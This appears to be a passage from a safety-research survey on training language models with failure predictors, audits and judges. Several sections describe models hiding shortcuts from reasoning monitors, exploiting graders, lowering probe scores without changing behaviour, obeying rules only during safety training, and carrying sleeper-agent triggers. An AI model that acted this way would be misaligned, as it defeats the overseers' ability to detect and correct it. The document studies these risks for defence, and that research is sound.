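Hints can help much more in principle. Suppose a solution needs six correct steps and the model finds each with probability 1/10. It will succeed about once in a million tries. If a hint supplies the first five steps, the model needs only ten tries on average to find the last one. Once it has learned that step, the hint can shrink to four steps, and so on. The total is about 60 tries if the model masters each step before the next. *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for an idealised model of reasoning. The number of samples needed grows polynomially if hints are gradually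 removed or the task is gradually lengthened, but exponentially if the model trains directly on the full task. The paper's simulations agree with the theory.

The practical evidence for hints is less clear. For prompts with an estimated failure rate above 80%, DARE adds eight tries in which the model sees one of its own earlier right answers. Hints can't help with prompts the model has never answered correctly, which get 16 ordinary tries. The complete method did raise accuracy on the hardest fifth of difficulty levels from 45.5% to 53.6%, whereas selecting prompts with DARE's estimates alone lowered it to 43.3%.

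It is hard to tell how much the hints contributed. With the published settings, DARE is about five billion times less likely to draw a prompt with an 80% failure rate than one with a 50% failure rate, so it should hardly ever draw the prompts that get hints. In a separate test, adding the hard-prompt training to ordinary GRPO reportedly improved a 7-billion-parameter model by 8.6 points. But the baseline scores in that test match those of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on three benchmarks, which suggests a mistake and makes the gain unreliable.

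Demonstrations don't require the main model to succeed at all, and they helped Karli and Fitzgerald's robot. For language models, the nearest equivalent is Gupta and colleagues' fine-tuning on safe answers to hard attacks. But they had dropped every prompt that produced no safe answer, so their results don't cover cases where no attempt succeeds.

Easier variants of a task give the model something it can already partly do. Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, prove that learning in well-chosen stages needs fewer total samples than learning the hard task directly. They also report substantial gains in experiments.

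Sorting existing prompts from easy to hard is less reliable. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026) compared three ways of ordering training examples.

| Task | Easy to hard | Mixed difficulty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| Multi-step arithmetic problems | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
| Code | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

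Each order gave better results in one comparison. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* found that ordering problems by difficulty had no robust advantage over random order in deductive reasoning, with either supervised training or reinforcement learning. Sudoku may suit the easy-to-hard order because filling in a few blanks is practice for filling in many. An easy programming problem may have little in common with a hard one. A developer who wants to fix a particular failure therefore probably needs easier versions of that prompt.

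## How flags become unreliable as training proceeds

Targeted training first removes the failures that the predictor recognises, so the same success that improves the main model makes the flags worse.

### The predictor goes out of date

In the earlier example of a million inputs, the predictor flagged 800 of the 1,000 failures, along with 49,950 successes. Suppose the developer trains on the flagged inputs and fixes all 800 failures without causing new ones. On the same inputs, the same predictor now flags 50,750 on which the main model succeeds and none of the 200 on which it still fails. Its AUROC has fallen from 0.875 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

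Real training rarely fixes every flagged failure, so the drop is usually smaller. But training can also cause kinds of failure that the predictor was not fitted to detect. When Gupta and colleagues trained a model to refuse attacks, it began to refuse most harmless prompts that looked like attacks. A predictor fitted to harmful answers would not have flagged these refusals.

Training also changes the activations that a probe reads. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) measured how much this affects probes that detect harmful requests. Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four base models using XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts with alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?") and 200 harmful ones with the same words ("How can I kill a person?"). Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: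 the developer's chat model and a "distilled" model trained to imitate the reasoning of the stronger DeepSeek-R1.

The first three numeric columns give AUROCs on XSTest prompts of a type the probe was not trained on. The last two give AUROCs on OR-Bench, a separate set of prompts, with the probe applied to the base model.

| Base model | Base | Distilled | Chat | Harmless but alarming prompts flagged | Toxic prompts caught at a threshold set on XSTest |
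|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.872 | 29% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.925 | 35% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.926 | 42% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.938 | 29% | 34% |

The probes ranked prompts about as well on the successors as on the base models, even though the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. On the distilled models, where the rotation was 30° to 35°, the probes would have kept 82% to 86% of the separation (the cosine of the angle) if nothing else had changed and the two groups of prompts formed round clouds. They kept 88% to 98%, so part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

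The probes' performance fell more on new prompts than on new models. On OR-Bench, the base models' probes had AUROCs of only 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a text-only classifier. Thresholds transferred even less well. The threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones, because those prompts got lower scores. At the default threshold, a 50% estimated chance of harm, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation process, so some of these apparent false alarms may be correct.

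These probes also had an easier task than predicting failure, because a request stays harmful or harmless whichever model receives it. Since failure does depend on the model, Tsatsos shows that a probe can still read much the same information after retraining, but not that the information still predicts failure. This difference may matter especially after reinforcement learning. In a preliminary run, the available models trained with reinforcement learning had nearly the same activations as their base models, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998. A probe trained on a base model would give such a model almost the same scores, even on prompts where the model's behaviour had changed.

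The usual remedy is to refit the predictor after each round, as SafeDAgger does. A fixed threshold also has to be rechecked with new labels. Checking that it still catches 90% of failures, with a standard error of 3 percentage points, takes about 100 known failures. At a base rate of 0.1%, finding that many by random sampling would take about 100,000 labels. Flagging the top 5% of scores avoids this labeling and keeps the judge's workload constant, but it can't ensure that the top 5% still contains many failures.

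### Failures that nobody labels

Refitting helps only if the new labels include the failures the old predictor missed. In the example, 200 failures remain among 949,250 unflagged inputs. If the judge checks only flagged inputs, none of the 200 gets a label, so the predictor is refitted without the examples it would need to learn to flag them.

The obvious safeguard is a random audit, in which the judge also checks some unflagged inputs. The true failure rate among unflagged inputs is 200 / 949,250, or 0.021%. If an audit of n inputs finds no failures, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. The table shows what we can learn from audits of different sizes.

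| Inputs audited | Chance of finding no failure | Remaining failures that a clean audit can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 81% | up to 2,850 |
| 3,000 | 53% | up to 950 |
| 14,000 | 5% | up to 200 |
| 50,000 | less than 0.01% | up to 57 |

An audit of 3,000 inputs will probably find no failures. That would put an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, the same as the main model's rate before any training. Confirming a rate as low as the true one takes about 14,000 labels, and even then the estimate is rough. An audit of that size finds three failures on average, and finding three is compatible with anywhere from about 40 to 585 failures in the whole unflagged set.

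Measuring what the flags miss takes 14,000 more labels, which is reasonable compared with the 50,750 flagged inputs the judge has already checked. Learning to predict the missed failures takes far more. If a new predictor needs 100 missed failures as examples, finding them by random auditing would take about 475,000 labels.

A developer can use scores below the threshold to find missed failures with fewer labels. Suppose half of the missed failures are among the highest-scoring tenth of unflagged inputs. The failure rate there is about 0.1%, so labeling 2,850 of those inputs would give a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. The other half have low scores, and only random auditing is likely to find them. A developer can divide the audit between the two groups and weight the results, as Uesato and colleagues did with their simulated agents.

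A low bound on the failure rate may also be less reassuring than it seems, because a widely used model gets so many chances to fail. Hubinger, in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), considers a tester who starts out treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next m uses is

m / (n + m + 1)

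After 3,000 clean tests, the risk of at least one failure is 25% over 1,000 uses and 99.7% over a million. The starting assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since most developers have some reason to expect a low failure rate. If the first failure is recoverable and only a second would do lasting harm, the risk of lasting harm over 1,000 uses is about 6% instead of 25%. Reducing the risk that far by testing alone would take about 15,000 clean tests.

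All of these figures assume that the audited inputs resemble those the model will receive in use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) finds no reliable way to quantify the risk of unexpected failures, and concludes that safety training has to focus on finding new failures and responding to them before they cause unacceptable harm.

### When the judge makes the same mistakes

An audit can count only the failures that its judge recognises. Suppose a coding model gives a right answer 50% of the time, a wrong answer that fails the tests 40% of the time, and a wrong answer that passes them 10% of the time. If training removes every answer that fails the tests and leaves the other two kinds in the same proportion, right answers will rise from 50% to 83%, and wrong answers that pass the tests will rise from 10% to 17%. Every answer will then pass the tests, so an audit that uses them will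 find no failures, and a predictor trained on the test results will have none to learn from.

The effect of the judge's errors on the predictor depends heavily on whether they are random. If the judge misses a random fifth of all failures, the predicted probabilities will be too low, but the predictor can still learn what failures look like from the other four-fifths. If the judge always misses the same kind of failure, the predictor learns that this kind is safe. An agreement rate alone, such as the 80% that Broadwater and Broadwater report between their automated judge and a human rater, doesn't show whether the errors are random.

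A second judge helps only if its errors differ from the first judge's. If each judge misses 10% of failures, 1% get past both when their misses are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same ones. Ashuach and colleagues found that language models mostly fail on the same questions, so a judge built from a similar model could accept many of the main model's mistakes. This evidence is indirect, because recognising a wrong answer is sometimes easier than producing a right one.

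Training can also make the main model more prone to errors that the judge misses. The *International AI Safety Report* describes growing evidence that training on imperfect human feedback leads models to make errors that are harder to spot on difficult questions.

The best check draws on different information, such as running a program in real use instead of only testing it, or asking a specialist. If 17% of accepted answers are wrong, a specialist who checks 300 of them would find about 50 mistakes, enough to show which kind of error the tests miss. When mistakes are rarer, a specialist, like any other auditor, has to check more answers to find the same number.

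Shah and colleagues also propose "amplified oversight", which uses AI to help a human judge answers. In one version, two copies of a model look for flaws in each other's answers and explain them to the human. If one copy makes a subtle mistake that the human would miss, the other has a reason to point it out. This could expose mistakes that a model can recognise but would not mention unprompted. The method is less promising for mistakes that neither copy recognises. For tests of safeguards against misuse, Shah and colleagues recommend using testers who did not help develop the safeguards, so that the two groups are less likely to overlook the same problems.

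### Training on a flag and training against it

In targeted training, the predictor's score f decides only which inputs the main model trains on. The reward r for each answer comes from the judge. A developer could instead make the score part of the reward, for example by training the model to maximise

r − λf

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The model can then increase its reward by lowering f, whether or not its behaviour improves.

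How easily a model can learn to lower a predictor's score without fixing the bad behaviour depends on the predictor's input. A classifier that reads only the text of a fixed prompt gives the same score whatever the model does, so penalising that score gives the model no training signal. An agent has more influence over its inputs, and it could learn to reach situations that the predictor wrongly scores as safe. A linear probe may be the easiest predictor to fool. Its score depends on only one direction in an activation space with several thousand dimensions, so training might shift the activations along that direction and leave the cause of the bad behaviour intact.

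*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) makes the same distinction for helper models in general. A main system is more likely to exploit a helper whose output directly supplies its training signal than one whose output is largely independent of the training goal. Using a predictor to select inputs is much closer to the second, safer arrangement. However, this protects only the predictor, because the judge still supplies the main model's training signal.

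Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses this incentive for agents that earn a reward for completing a task and a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. Let b be the extra reward from breaking the rule, d the chance of detection and c the penalty. Breaking the rule pays if

b > d × c

If breaking the rule earns an extra reward of 5 but carries a 30% chance of detection and a penalty of 20, the expected penalty is 6, so the agent does better by obeying. If further training teaches the agent to halve its chance of detection, the expected penalty falls to 3 and the agent does better by breaking the rule. Baum concludes that improving the monitor can help but doesn't remove the incentive, and that more training can make an agent less safe.

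A developer has some ways to change these incentives. For example, if the penalty were raised to 100, the agent would get more reward on average by obeying as long as the chance of detection stayed above 5%. However, a large penalty also punishes the agent heavily when the monitor raises a false alarm, which could make the agent avoid useful actions.

Some evidence suggests that current models respond to what they believe about their judges. *why do models task game* (2026) investigated why several models exploit flaws in how their work is scored. Changing DeepSeek v4 Pro's beliefs about oversight and about the grader's ability changed whether it exploited these flaws.

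Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that seems to have hidden a warning sign without removing the behaviour. A penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

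Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives more detail in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The 61% refers to how often words related to shortcuts appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. A developer who counted only the words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking, though it was probably growing.

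If those features track the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end of training for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. The words therefore declined much faster than the admissions, perhaps because the model began describing its shortcuts more briefly or in different terms.

In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the penalty, the words appeared about as often throughout. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty made the model discuss shortcuts less. It doesn't show that the penalty made the model take more shortcuts, since those may have increased for other reasons as training went on. The run was also small and did not contribute to any released model, so the effect could be larger or smaller in other runs.

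Losing this signal would make cheating harder to detect. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that reading a model's reasoning can reveal cheating far more effectively than watching only its actions and outputs. Google cites the Gemini result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

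Shah and colleagues, also at Google, generally advise using different techniques to train a model and to check it afterwards. When bad behaviour disappears during training against a judge, either the model has improved or it has learned to misbehave in ways the judge can't detect, and the developer can't use the same judge to find out which. If the developer plans to examine the model's activations after training, it may be wise not to give the training judge the same tools.

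For targeted training, this suggests selecting inputs without at least one of the predictors. A developer might select inputs with a text classifier and reserve an activation probe for the final check. Where possible, the two should be trained on labels from different judges, because a probe trained on the same judge's labels would still reproduce that judge's mistakes.

Keeping the alarms completely separate from training is difficult, because developers prefer versions of a model that set off fewer of them. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this preference could select a version that is better at hiding its behaviour, but they expect the effect to be minor. Choosing the best of ten versions involves far less optimisation than thousands of training updates against the same alarm. The risk would grow if developers repeated the choice many times without a fresh check.

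### Inputs that nobody can construct

Some failures might escape even an excellent judge, because no one can produce the inputs that cause them. Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, the product of two very large primes that nobody knew when he proposed the example. He imagined a model that behaves well unless its input contains those primes. The model can check a candidate pair with a single multiplication, but a developer must factor RSA-2048 to trigger the failure. Even perfect knowledge of how the model works would not help the developer find the primes. If someone publishes them after the model's release, the model will misbehave on inputs that contain them.

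A predictor trained on the model's record would have no examples of this failure, however long the developer tested. Searching for inputs with high predicted failure would not help either, because the model does not fail on inputs with almost the right primes.

The example is artificial, but a model could use a simpler condition to similar effect, such as the date, which Hubinger suggests. A developer can type a false date into a prompt, but can't easily write a convincing version of next year's news. Baum likewise warns that a model that can tell safety training from ordinary tasks may learn to obey safety rules only during safety training.

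Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary describes a dangerous input instead of constructing it. For example, the adversary can write "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. An overseer then estimates how likely the model is to misbehave on an input that fits the description, and the developer trains the model to lower that estimate. This works only if the adversary can find a description that reveals likely misbehavior whenever one exists, and if a good model can avoid misbehaving under every permitted description.

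Some descriptions would condemn any model. "An input on which the model misbehaves" is one, because it assumes the failure it is supposed to reveal. Christiano wanted to exclude such descriptions. Hubinger instead weights each description D by how likely it is to come true in use:

estimated risk = largest value of P(D) × P(misbehaviour | D)

If the factors have a 1% chance of appearing in an input and the model would then misbehave 90% of the time, the estimated risk is 0.9%. The troublesome description is now harmless because, although misbehaviour is certain when the description applies, it applies only as often as the model misbehaves. Multiplying the two probabilities therefore gives the model's true failure rate.

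The overseer has to estimate the chance of misbehaviour from the model's internal computations, without running the model on such an input. This is the hard part, and Hubinger thinks the approach has little chance of success without much better tools for understanding those computations. An overseer who can't rule out a failure should treat the model as risky, so the approach works only if some capable model is transparent enough to pass. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition.

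The human overseer in this proposal also judges with help from the model being overseen, which could be misleading if the model is deceptive. Hubinger suggests relying on an older version of the model that the developer already trusts and, if a problem appears, searching back through saved versions to find where it began.

Relaxed adversarial training remains theoretical, and Google's experience with Gemini raises a concern about it. The method directly trains the model to lower the overseer's estimate, which is itself a predicted failure score. The model could learn to score as safe on the overseer's tools without becoming safe. The same objection applies to Wu and Hilton's untested idea of training a model to lower an activation-based estimate of its failure probability.

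Latent adversarial training avoids some of this problem by changing the model's activations and then judging what the model does. Suppose the model has an internal signal that means "the factors are present". The adversary can switch the signal on without knowing the factors, see the bad behaviour, and train the model to behave well anyway. If h stands for the activations and δ for the adversary's change to them, training looks for the model weights that minimise

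largest loss on h + δ, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε keeps the changes small. The loss is still computed from the model's behaviour, so training can't reduce it just by making a probe classify the model as safe.

There is encouraging but limited evidence that hidden triggers leave a usable internal signal. Tsatsos cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. They subtracted a model's average activations on one prompt from those on a contrasting prompt, which gave a direction that detected the trigger. Such directions also worked across sleeper agents with different hidden goals, as long as the models shared a base model. However, a model that developed a trigger without being deliberately trained to might represent it differently. The vector that Angell and colleagues added to bring out rare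 harmful answers also gives some support, although ordinary sampling could have found those answers too.

Shah and colleagues point out that the adversary must be restricted in which internal states it can create, because some would amount to a belief that the developer wants the bad action. For example, suppose an agent deletes files only on request. If the adversary makes it believe that the user has asked for a deletion, deleting the files is the right response, and training against it would teach the agent to ignore its users. A tight limit on δ reduces this risk but may also prevent the adversary from activating the signal that matters.

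The model may also have no such signal to switch on. It could spread the check for the factors across many computations, or store its harmful behaviour in a form that only the factors can unlock, like an encrypted file. The adversary would then have to supply the factors. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce such a lock, but someone with access to the model's weights might be able to install one.
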